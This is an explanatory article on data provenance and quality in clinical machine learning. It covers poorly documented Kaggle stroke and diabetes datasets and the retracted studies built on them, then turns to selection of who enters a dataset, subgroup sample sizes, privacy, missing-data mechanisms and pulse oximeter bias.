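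Kaggle is a Google-owned website where people share datasets and compete to build models. It has more than 550,000 datasets and 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for data for a thesis when he found health datasets on Kaggle with no information about where they came from.

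In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of these files, the Stroke Prediction Dataset and the Diabetes Prediction Dataset. The stroke file has 5,110 rows, each supposedly a patient, with columns such as age, type of work, blood glucose, body mass index (BMI) and smoking. In 249 rows, the patient had a stroke.

The team assessed both files using TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies that build or test clinical prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* has a 27-item checklist, and several items concern data. Authors should name the type of source, such as a trial, a registry or routine care, and explain why they chose it. They should give the dates when patients entered and when follow-up ended, the number and location of the centres, and the eligibility criteria. They should also define the outcome the model predicts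 and the predictors it uses, including how and when each was measured, and report ethical approval and funding.

Gibson and colleagues used nine items to check provenance. ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026) summarises the items as covering who collected the data, where, when and under what conditions, how the collectors sampled patients, and whether they had ethical approval. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026). TRIPOD+AI is meant for researchers who report model studies, not for people who upload data, but those researchers can't report dates that the uploader left out.

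A blank description doesn't prove that data are fake, but the two files also contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. In the stroke file, only about 4% of BMI values are blank. Real records usually have many more gaps, because clinicians don't order every test for every patient.

Both signs have innocent explanations. Two real patients can look identical in a file with few columns and rounded values, and a curator may have deleted incomplete rows. A provenance statement could have shown whether this happened. Gibson and colleagues conclude that they could not verify the authenticity of either dataset, but they stop short of claiming that someone invented the patients. Their uncertainty is enough reason to keep the data out of medical research. Even if the patients are real, duplicates split between the training and test sets can inflate a model's results.

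The team found 125 peer-reviewed studies with models based on these data, one more than in its February preprint. The studies' first authors were in 32 countries. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent registered to two Californian universities cited one model. Developers had built a further 11 models into tools for computers or phones. Two of the tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic covered the study.

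The evidence of clinical use seems thin, since it consists of claims by the models' developers. Retraction Watch describes one article in which they said a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, another in which they claimed a model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third in which they said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic.

Nobody has measured any harm to patients. Gibson and colleagues warn that poor predictions can lead to patients missing treatment they need or getting treatment they don't. They found no policy documents that cited the model studies. A model trained on invented patients might even rank real ones fairly well, if the invented data included familiar facts such as the rise in stroke risk with age. Finding out would require testing the models on real patients from a known source.

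### How the data gained credibility

Kaggle relies on its users to describe the data they upload, and it gives rankings and badges to those whose datasets are popular. Adrian Barnett, a co-author of the study, says people might put these on their CVs.

Kaggle also gives each dataset a usability score out of ten, using weights that it has not disclosed. Chicco, Fabris and Jurman (2025), in *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, estimated the weights by finding datasets that lacked a single field and checking how many points they had lost. The estimates correctly predicted the scores of five other datasets. By their estimates, stating the source is worth about 5.9% of the total, the same as adding a cover image and half as much as adding a subtitle, so a dataset that doesn't state its source can still score 9.4.

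Researchers then treated the files as patient records, and some named a source where none had been given. Two papers linked the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh. Others credited clinical volunteers, health records from the consultancy McKinsey & Company, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization. Barnett says most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may have guessed or copied from an earlier paper, which would still mislead readers.

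Each published paper also gave later authors another reference to cite. Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns about one paper on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. The paper's corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset, and wrote that this made it "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". That is a fair defence of using the file to compare algorithms, which needs only a shared table, but it is not evidence that the rows describe patients, because all 26 papers relied on the same upload.

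Eighty-six review articles then cited the models. Readers of these reviews see a reference to a peer-reviewed paper and have to follow it to reach the Kaggle page. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect", because few people look at the data once a review has cited the paper. Graham Walker, a founder of the medical calculator site MDCalc, wrote that each layer "assumed the previous one had done the work".

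Even criticism of the dataset has been used to justify using it. In July 2026, researchers defended training a stroke model on the dataset in another preprint by calling it "widely adopted", as Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports. They cited Barnett's own work for the figure of more than 100 articles.

Consumers who have only an undocumented file can at least disclose that its provenance is unknown. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* stated that it could not confirm whether the measurements in its 1,000 public records came from real patients or were partly or entirely synthetic. It therefore treated the file as a benchmark for methods, which is defensible as long as nobody later presents the model as a test for disease. One of the papers using the Kaggle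 data also acknowledged that the provenance was missing but still made clinical recommendations.

### Kaggle's reply and the retractions

A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site, but that people should use such datasets to compare and build models, not as "primary evidence" in medicine. The two datasets did not violate Kaggle's terms of service. Leaving that judgment to users would be reasonable if the pages made clear which data were synthetic, but nobody has established whether these two datasets are. Kaggle told Gibson that it was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data.

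Journals have begun to retract affected papers. *Scientific Reports* retracted Ramzan's paper in April 2026 because the authors could not provide information about the provenance or accuracy of the data. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) quotes a June retraction notice that names both datasets and gives the same basic reason. The most recent total, from QUT, is seven retractions by 10 July, or about 6% of the 125 studies. Gibson and Barnett had asked journals to attach an expression of concern to every affected article. They also want Kaggle to remove the two datasets, but the stroke file was still online in late July.

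Kaggle did remove a third dataset that Barnett had criticised, a folder of 1,024 photographs supposedly showing different stroke patients. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke, and others showed Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney. Barnett's complaint that the collection was "scientific nonsense" had no effect, but Kaggle removed it after he matched four of the photographs to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and the journal complained about copyright.

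Several of the dental photographs appear to show a minor. According to Barnett, the article's authors had obtained consent and had not expected the image to spread across the internet. A consumer of the Kaggle folder could not find out what she or her family had agreed to. *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper based on the photographs on 29 June and removed its content to protect the people pictured.

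Gibson and colleagues chose two widely used datasets that lacked a clear source, so their study can't show how common such datasets are. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the problem is enormous or the team was "just unlucky".

Evidence from other parts of the field is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found that most studies described their data source and population, although the reviewers judged 45 of 75 to be at high risk of bias. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found poor adherence to reporting guidelines, especially in machine learning studies. The comparison with conventional studies is a little unfair, because the reviewers judged the machine learning studies by TRIPOD+AI and the conventional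 ones by the older TRIPOD.

### Other heavily reused datasets

More than a dozen papers published since 2023 claim that AI can predict a person's blood type from a fingerprint. The papers used several image collections on Kaggle, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). Researchers in Australia say the images all appear to come from one earlier dataset, SOCOFing, which has no information on blood type. If they are right, someone added the blood types later, and the high accuracy the papers report is not evidence that the method works on real people.

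A curator who is still paying attention can correct such a mistake quickly. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that tested lie-detection models on EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The papers listed Wolsink's open dataset as one of their two sources, but it contains no EEGs. A decision to retract came three days after a comment pointing this out. The Kaggle stroke data have no known hospital or research team behind them, so nobody could settle the question this way.

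Consumers can also check provenance themselves. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* pooled three datasets of eye images, rebuilt the pooled set after it failed the study's provenance audit, and published the results from both versions.

Even when a dataset's source is well known, consumers can lose sight of what the data can support. One popular dataset for research on chronic kidney disease is a benchmark from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for the disease and gave the UCI dataset its own category. Of the 169 studies, 122 only detected or classified disease that was already present, and 46 clearly involved predicting the future. None of those 46 was based on a public benchmark.

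To learn to predict kidney disease, a model needs measurements from one date and an outcome from a later one. If the blood results and the diagnosis come from about the same time, the model can at most learn to recognise patients who are already ill. Doctors call kidney disease chronic only after abnormalities have persisted for at least three months, so a consumer also needs to know whether the label is based on one visit or several. Authors often call both tasks "prediction", so the dates in a provenance statement are more informative than the paper's title.

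Reuse also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Suleiman and colleagues recorded which studies shared a dataset to avoid counting repeated tests on the same patients as independent confirmation. They warn that developers can reach near-perfect accuracy by working repeatedly on small public benchmarks, while more varied groups of patients often give lower but more informative results. Only four of the 169 studies used an independent external cohort or dataset. The team searched only one publication database, Scopus, and may have missed some studies.

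Diabetes researchers have relied even more heavily on one file. *i2b2-ML* describes it as 768 records of women of Pima heritage aged 21 or over, each with eight measurements and a yes-or-no label for diabetes. Researchers collected the records in Arizona in the late 1980s. According to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained models on this file. The same paper cites research in which the AUC of models built on such narrow or dated groups fell by 0.06 to 0.11 when researchers tested them on real-world populations.

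Still, the Pima file has an advantage over the Kaggle diabetes data because developers know where and when its records came from. Before training a model, they can see that the file contains no men and that its measurements are more than 35 years old.

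## Who is in the data, and who was left out

Most gaps are harder to spot than the lack of men in the Pima file, because a dataset has no rows for people who never reached a clinic, refused consent or couldn't use the app. The curator therefore needs to document how people entered the dataset as well as which groups they belong to.

### From everyone with the disease to the released file

People drop out at several points between falling ill and appearing in a dataset, and some groups drop out faster than others.

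| Filter | Who may drop out | What the curator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Access to care | People who can't afford treatment or the journey to it | Who can use the service, what it costs, which area it covers |
| Referral | People whose doctor never sends them to a specialist | Who refers patients, and by what rule |
| Inclusion criteria | People with a second illness, for example | The exact criteria, and how many people each one removed |
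| Consent | People who distrust research or never saw the form | Opt-in or opt-out, how many were asked, how many refused |
| Language | People who don't speak the language of the staff, form or app | Languages on offer, and whether there were interpreters |
| Device use | People without a suitable phone, or with poor sight or a tremor | What the device required, how many started and how many stopped |
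| Removal of incomplete records | People who had fewer tests or missed a follow-up | The rule, how many it removed, and how they differed from the rest |

Referral can affect which illnesses appear in a dataset, as well as which people. The skin images in *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images* came only from lesions that dermatologists had selected for biopsy. A model trained on them has probably seen few of the harmless moles that a family doctor sees every day.

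Follow-up can also leave people out. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a scan after a head injury, excluded patients they could not reach afterwards. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh et al., 2025) uses this as an example of how a study can lose people who have low incomes or disabilities, have no phone, or speak a different language.

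Curators can report these losses by giving the number of patients who remain at each step from the eligible population to the released file. The next table gives these counts for the fictional Marle Valley Trust, whose diabetes dataset had 8,214 patients. It also covers the case of a developer who wants blood sugar readings from patients' home monitors, which upload through an English-only app.

| Step | People | Of whom need an interpreter |
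|---|---|---|
| Adults in the area with type 2 diabetes (estimate) | 21,000 | 1,680 (8.0%) |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 17,500 | 1,190 (6.8%) |
| Family doctor referred them to a clinic | 10,100 | 560 (5.5%) |
| Attended | 8,526 | 402 (4.7%) |
| Did not opt out: the released file | 8,214 | 371 (4.5%) |
| Upload readings from a home monitor | 3,070 | 52 (1.7%) |
| Have complete blood results: the developer's file | 2,460 | 31 (1.3%) |

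Anyone with the final file can count the 31 people, but can't work out from it that the area has 1,680 like them. The trust has to supply the first five rows and the developer the last two. The top row will often be a rough estimate or "unknown", but even that gives a consumer more information than a flow that starts with the people who reached the clinic.

Removing incomplete records can exclude more patients than any other filter. *Towards Quantification of Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2019) compared a new model for predicting kidney failure with an established score that needs two kidney tests. Of 198,362 women, 4,116 qualified for the score, including only two of the 64 with kidney failure. Of 126,305 men, 3,565 qualified, including six of the 102 with kidney failure. A developer who kept only patients with both tests would have lost 158 of the 166 cases of kidney failure.

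### What to disclose about groups

Curators also have to describe the people who remain in the dataset. Alderman and colleagues ask them to explain why they reported certain groups and how they defined the categories, because definitions of race and ethnicity differ between countries.

The curator then states who recorded each attribute. Alderman and colleagues prefer patients to describe themselves wherever possible. The consumer needs to know if a nurse chose the category or software inferred it from another dataset. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also ask whether patients knew this information was being collected, whether they can correct it later (after a change of gender, for example), and whether local rules prevent its collection.

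Many curators merge categories, especially when they combine data from hospitals that used different lists. They should explain why and how and, if possible, supply the original values. A model might work well for patients of Chinese origin and badly for those of Bangladeshi origin, and a single "Asian" category would hide the difference. Some curators go further and delete the records of people who don't fit a category, such as patients recorded as neither male nor female.

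Alderman and colleagues want curators to report what share of patients are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and why. The three can mean different things, since the patient may not have been asked, may have found no suitable option on the form, or may have declined to answer. The shares also limit what a consumer can conclude. If 2% of patients are recorded as belonging to a group and 11% are "unknown", the group's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 13%, even if every recorded answer is right.

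The last item is groups that a consumer would expect to find but won't. Nobody needs an explanation for the lack of adults in a set of children's X-rays. A lack of wheelchair users in a trial dataset does need one, because they may have been unable to get to the appointment that decided who could join. Marle Valley's curator might write:

> We report age, sex, ethnicity and need for an interpreter because our clinics record them. We have no data on disability or income. Until 2020, reception staff entered ethnicity, sometimes without asking. Patients now choose it themselves on a tablet. Our two hospitals used different lists, so we merged 16 categories into six and kept the originals in a separate column. Ethnicity is "unknown" for 11% of patients, mostly those who last attended before 2020, "other" for 4% and "prefer not to say" for 1%. The dataset includes nobody from the local prison,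 which has its own doctor, and few people from the northern villages, which are two hours from a clinic by bus.

### Sample size within a group

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients. One ethnic group makes up 2% of them, or 200 people, and 5% of that group, or 10 people, have the disease. If a model detects 8 of those 10 cases, its sensitivity in the group is 80%, but it could easily have detected one or two more or fewer.

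A 95% confidence interval shows roughly which true values are compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a version that copes well with small numbers. For a measured sensitivity *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is 10, because healthy people don't count towards sensitivity, and the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The model might miss half the cases in this group or hardly any. (The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 55% to 105%, which is impossible.)

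If 5% of the other 9,800 patients are also ill, there are 490 cases among them, and a sensitivity of 80% for those cases has an interval of about 76% to 83%. Readers can learn almost nothing about the small group from the overall sensitivity, which would be 80% if the model found 8 of the group's 10 cases and 79% if it found 3.

Estimating sensitivity to within about ten percentage points would take around 60 cases in the group, which means 60,000 patients at the same proportions. The estimate is even less precise if the developer sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, because the test set then has only two cases from the group and the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Curators should therefore report how many people in each group have the condition, as well as each group's size.

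Published results can have the same problem. In the kidney failure study, the new model had an AUC of 0.88 for women overall but 0.55 for those who qualified for the established score. *Towards Quantification of Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* describes this as severe underperformance. But only two of the qualifying women had kidney failure, so the 0.55 depends on how the model ranked those two. The established score's AUC of 0.99 for men is based on six men with kidney failure.

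### What reviews have found

In *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined 94 eye-image datasets that anyone could download, with 507,724 images in total. They found no demographic information, even in aggregate, for 74% of the datasets. Only 15% came with inclusion and exclusion criteria, and 21% with information on whether anyone had sought patients' consent. Thirty-four datasets came from Europe and one from sub-Saharan Africa, while 13 had no stated country.

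Skin image datasets recorded age and sex far more often than skin type, the attribute that most affects how skin looks in a photograph. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) covers 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. Age and sex were each available for about three-quarters of the images, ethnicity for 1.3% and skin type for 2.1%. MDedge quotes the paper's finding that the two datasets with ethnicity data had no images from people of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background. Some people's ethnicity was recorded as "Brazilian", which is a nationality.

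Newer reviews suggest that little has changed. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (2024) identified 54 public datasets in 132 papers and again found that skin type was seldom reported. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found 35 public datasets, three of which had skin-tone annotations. More than 70% of the contributors were from North America, Europe or Oceania. The reviews used different search methods, and some counted images while others counted datasets, so their figures can't be used to show a trend.

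Who is left out of the training data affects how well a model works. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a 2024 review, reports that models trained mainly on light skin performed much worse on darker skin. A model trained mostly on East Asian patients also did poorly on White Americans.

A low share of dark skin in a dataset can reflect the patient population rather than a sampling mistake. Fewer than 2% of the images in *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images* showed dark skin, and the paper suggests that this may partly reflect who gets skin cancer. That is reasonable, but even a dataset that perfectly matches a clinic's patients can include too few dark-skinned people to test how well a model works for them.

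Obra and colleagues looked at 690 clinical decision instruments on MDCalc, which are scores and rules that help clinicians diagnose or treat patients. Most are much simpler than a modern machine learning model, with a median of five inputs, but developers still derive them from data on particular patients. In the typical development study, 73% of participants were White and 55% were male. Men outnumbered women in the studies behind 242 of the 374 instruments with figures on sex. Another 25 instruments came from studies of one sex only, usually for a good reason such as ovarian cancer, but one was a depression scale.

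Obra and colleagues claim only "potential" bias because they did not test whether the instruments work less well for any group. They also compared participants with the US population, which is a crude standard for a disease that mainly affects men or a score developed in Europe. The sample sizes are a more direct reason for concern. The median study had 853 participants, so a group making up 2% of them would have 17 people, and only about one case if 5% of those people were ill.

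### A kidney model trained mostly on men

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Its data came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats former members of the armed forces. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, reports that the data covered 703,782 patients, 93.6% of them male. Fortune had already reported in 2019 that the model performed worse for women, and attributed this to their small share of the data.

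That explanation may be too simple. The remaining 6.4% comes to about 45,000 women, which is more than many medical datasets have in total.

In a follow-up study described in University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt parts of the model and tested it on 278,813 hospital stays at the VA and 165,359 at their own university, where the numbers of men and women were closer. The model performed worse for women in both places. For the most severe kidney injuries, the AUC was about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*.

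Cao's team then used Michigan data to extend the model from 160 to 170 decision trees. This largely closed the gap at Michigan, but the gap grew at the VA. Performance still differed when the team compared similar women from the two health systems. They suspect that VA staff care for men and women differently, though they haven't shown this directly. Their rebuilt model uses decision trees, while DeepMind's best-known results came from a neural network, so the figures are not a direct test of the original.

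Other kidney models have shown no such gap. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) trained models on intensive-care patients of one sex and tested them on the other. It found no problem after correcting for how common kidney injury was in each group. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes, but warns that its estimate for Hispanic patients rests on few observations. Perhaps intensive-care units monitor everyone so closely that there is less room for differences in care.

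One of the experts whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed would probably not think it was wrong to release or use such a one-sided dataset, because they found it acceptable for datasets to be "not fully representative as long as you know that from the beginning". For example, photographs taken with one camera from one angle are fine for a clinic that takes its photographs that way, but very poorly suited to an app that people use at home.

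Alderman and colleagues partly agree, but they expect more from developers. They say a developer's data should represent the people a product is for, and a developer who can't achieve this should name the missing groups, explain why they are missing and plan for the consequences. This division of responsibility seems right. The VA records are a good basis for a kidney alarm for male veterans, but a hospital that wants to use the alarm for women needs separate evidence that it works for them.

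Disclosure has limits, though. The 6% figure led people to check how the model performed for women, but they couldn't learn from it that care at the VA might differ by sex. Disclosure also doesn't help the people left out, who are less likely to benefit from whatever developers build with the data.

### Small groups and privacy

The more a curator discloses about a small group, the easier it is to identify its members. Suppose the Marle Valley file gives each patient's age, village and ethnicity, and only one woman over 80 in a village belongs to a particular ethnic minority. A neighbour who knows that she attends the clinic can find her row and read her diagnoses, even though the file has no names. Someone who can link the file to a second dataset about the same people may be able to identify many more. Identification can cause serious harm. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some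 countries a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution.

When publishing individual data would put people at risk, curators can compromise by publishing aggregate figures. For example, a curator might report that 2% of patients belong to a group without marking which rows are theirs. Consumers then know that the evidence for this group is thin, but they can't measure how a model performs for its members because they can't identify those patients' records.

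Aggregate figures can also identify people. If a curator publishes the total and every category except one, anyone can work out the missing number by subtraction. Merging the small group into "other" prevents this but also hides the group, which is one of the problems the recommendations are meant to solve. Alderman and colleagues ask curators to assess the risk of identification, document the assessment and justify their response. They acknowledge that even careful documentation could endanger minorities who already face persecution.

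A curator with enough staff could keep the sensitive column private, run a developer's model on the full records and return only the results for each group. This would protect patients better than releasing the column, but with 10 cases the result would still be somewhere between 49% and 94%.

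## Missing values, measurement error and change over time

Patients in a dataset rarely have a value in every column. Some recorded values come from devices that read too high or too low, and a value from 2014 may mean something different from the same value in 2022.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms of missingness by what the probability of a missing value depends on. For one column, such as a blood test result, let *X* be the patient's true value, whether or not anyone measured it. Let *Z* be everything else the dataset records about the patient, and let *M* = 1 if the value is missing.

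- Missing completely at random: P(*M* = 1 | *X*, *Z*) = P(*M* = 1). Every patient has the same chance of a blank, as when a technician drops a tray of samples.
- Missing at random: P(*M* = 1 | *X*, *Z*) = P(*M* = 1 | *Z*). The chance depends only on things in the file. For example, doctors order a kidney test more often for patients over 70, but among patients of the same age the order has nothing to do with the kidneys.
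- Missing not at random: P(*M* = 1 | *X*, *Z*) ≠ P(*M* = 1 | *Z*). The chance depends on the missing value itself, even among patients who look identical in the file. For example, people who have put on weight avoid the scales.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the missing values can be very unevenly spread and are random only among patients with the same *Z*. A real column can also have more than one missingness mechanism. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) cites research that found such a mixture in hospital records, where doctors were less likely to order a white blood cell count for patients who were doing well.

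Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have an infection. Doctors order a test for 80% of the infected patients and 20% of the uninfected ones, and the test is always right.

| | Ill | Well | Total | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31% |
| Not tested | 20 | 720 | 740 | 2.7% |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A consumer who drops the untested patients is left with a group in which 31% are ill, three times the true share. A model trained on this group will tend to overestimate risk in the hospital as a whole, and its test results will look too good. For example, the invented pneumonia model had a PPV of 47% when 10% of patients were ill. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV on these 260 patients would be 78%.

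*Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning* (2026) reports that most statistical software drops incomplete records by default. According to the review, this can bias findings unless values are missing completely at random, but it can work well for training prediction models.

Filling in averages causes a different problem. Suppose the test is a white blood cell count that averages 13 (thousand cells per microlitre) in ill patients and 6.5 in well ones, whether or not doctors test them. The average among the 260 tested patients is 8.5. If a consumer fills in that value for the other 740, the average for well patients rises to 8.1 and the average for ill patients falls to 12.1. The difference between the groups shrinks from 6.5 to 4. The file also has 740 people with the same count, so it understates how much patients vary.

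A better method, multiple imputation, predicts each missing value from the patient's other columns. It repeats the prediction several times with random variation, so that the results reflect the uncertainty about the missing values. Its usual form assumes that values are missing at random.

The consumer can't check that assumption in the example, because the file contains only 80 positive results, 180 negative results and 740 blanks. If a second hospital tested patients without regard to illness and got the same results, its file would be identical, but about 228 of its 740 untested patients would be ill, compared with 20 at the first hospital. Consumers can often rule out that values are missing completely at random, for example if blanks are more common among younger patients. But they usually can't tell whether the blanks are random given the file, because checking would require the missing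 values.

The curator may be able to find out how doctors chose whom to test. Suppose all 100 ill patients and 100 of the well ones had a cough. Doctors tested 80% of the patients with a cough and 12.5% of the other 800, which gives the same 260 tests. Half of the tested patients with a cough were ill, and none of those without one were. If the dataset has a column for cough, a consumer can apply these shares to all patients. Half of 200 plus none of 800 is 100 ill patients, which is the correct 10% of the hospital. But this works only if doctors went by the cough and not also by how ill the patient looked, and someone at the hospital has to supply that information.

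Recent reviews show how often published studies leave out even the basic facts about missing data:

- The amount. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* (2025) found no figure for 93 of 115 models (81%). In *Overcoming Missing Data* (2025), 22 of 51 studies of heart risk in people with diabetes gave a percentage, and these ranged from under 1% to almost 98%.
- The method. Zhong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury in Stroke Patients*, found none reported in 10 of 16 studies. The count was 11 of 23 in *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (2026) and 11 of 16 in *Are Machine Learning methods effective in detecting undiagnosed atrial fibrillation* (2025). In *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), it was 28 of 45 models.
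- The mechanism. Only 4 of the 51 studies of heart risk described one. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* (2025) found that 59 of 62 papers stated no assumption about why data were missing.

These reviews cover narrow topics, and some of the researchers may have handled missing data well without reporting it. The reviews also mostly concern consumers, who could have done more with the data they had. Three of the ten stroke studies that reported no method for handling missing data used MIMIC-III, where anyone with access can count the missing values. It is harder to find out why values are missing because curators seldom document the reasons, as the audit by Galanty and colleagues showed.

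For its diabetes dataset, the fictional Marle Valley Trust might publish a table like this:

| Column | Missing | Why | Differences between groups | What we did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine protein | 22% | Patients must bring a sample, and many forget | Missing for 35% of patients who need an interpreter and 21% of others | Left blank |
| Weight | 9% | Six of nine clinics can't weigh wheelchair users, and some patients decline | Unknown, because we have no data on disability | Left blank |
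| C-reactive protein | 81% | Doctors order it mainly when they suspect an infection | More complete for patients admitted to hospital | Left blank; a blank does not mean an average result |
| Smoking | 3% | Staff could skip the question until 2019 | More often missing for patients who last attended before 2019 | Filled 910 blanks with the patient's previous answer and marked them in a separate column |

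### Test orders as information

Missing values can improve a model's predictions as well as distort them. In the infection example, before any result is known, a patient with a test order has a 31% chance of being ill, compared with 2.7% for a patient without one. Researchers call this informative presence.

Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a laboratory test often predicted three-year survival better than its result. Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when the count was low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors usually order tests at night because they are worried about the patient.

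The time between tests also helped predict survival. Survival was 78.9% when a normal count came less than a day after the previous test, but 97.4% when an abnormally low count came at least a year after it. Across 210 tests that patients had taken at least twice, the best single predictor was the time since the previous test for 76, the result for 56 and the hour of the day for 47.

Of the 233 tests whose ordering was associated with survival, 22 were associated with better survival, including cholesterol tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

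Test results still matter. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model with both the result and the timing did better than a model with either alone. The models were deliberately simple, and the records came from 2005 and 2006. Early-morning tests are more common among inpatients, which explained some but not all of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

*A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* (2019) reports the same effect in intensive care, where markers for missing values helped to predict deaths and those for the columns with the most blanks were the most useful.

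In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial warning score that predicts whether a patient on a hospital ward will die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. They used 6,039 admissions to a Korean hospital, 217 of which ended in such an event. Lactate, a blood test doctors use to judge how sick someone is, was missing for over 80% of patients who stayed stable and about 7% of those who deteriorated.

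When a patient has no earlier result, the score uses a normal value, which is reasonable if doctors skip tests for people who seem well. The score's AUC was 0.918 with this method, 0.883 when the team filled the blanks with values close to the average, and 0.827 with a form of multiple imputation.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, since the score was designed to receive normal values. In a more convincing, separate experiment, the team built one model from age and five vital signs and another that also had a yes-or-no column for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests. Adding this column raised the AUC from 0.831 to 0.849, even though neither model included the test results. The gain is small, and several of the researchers work for the company that sells the score, but the finding fits the earlier studies.

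A model that learns from doctors' habits depends on those habits staying the same. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) uses synthetic data to illustrate how such a model can fail once hospitals adopt it and doctors learn which tests it relies on. If the hospital in the example started testing everyone on arrival, the chance of illness among tested patients would drop from 31% to 10%. The patients would be no healthier, but a model that treated a test order as a warning sign would raise too many alarms.

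Consumers therefore need to know who orders a test and why, and whether the rule has changed. Marle Valley's curator might write:

> Doctors order C-reactive protein tests mainly when they suspect an infection, so patients who have a result are more likely to be ill, whatever the result is. Since May 2021 our larger hospital has tested everyone who arrives at its emergency department. We supply the time of each order and the department that placed it.

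### Measurement error and the pulse oximeter

A column with no missing values can still contain wrong ones. A pulse oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs. The most reliable alternative, analysing blood drawn from an artery, is slower and more painful, so most oxygen values in hospital records come from oximeters.

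*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that England's health service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. The researchers collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings from 903 intensive-care patients and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of judging it by eye. For the same true oxygen level, oximeter readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

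This small difference had a large effect near the thresholds that people use to decide whether to seek help. When the true level was 92% or lower, which is worryingly low, the oximeter still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin, depending on the oximeter model. Readings vary by a few points anyway, so a shift of one point can push many more of them above the threshold.

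The error varies with oxygen level, so a consumer can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. All five oximeters read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so at high levels the readings for darker skin could be closer to the truth. Patients with darker skin also had fewer false alarms. The results may not apply to hospital oximeters, which the study didn't assess, or to healthier people, because the study's patients were critically ill and such patients often have poor circulation in their fingers.

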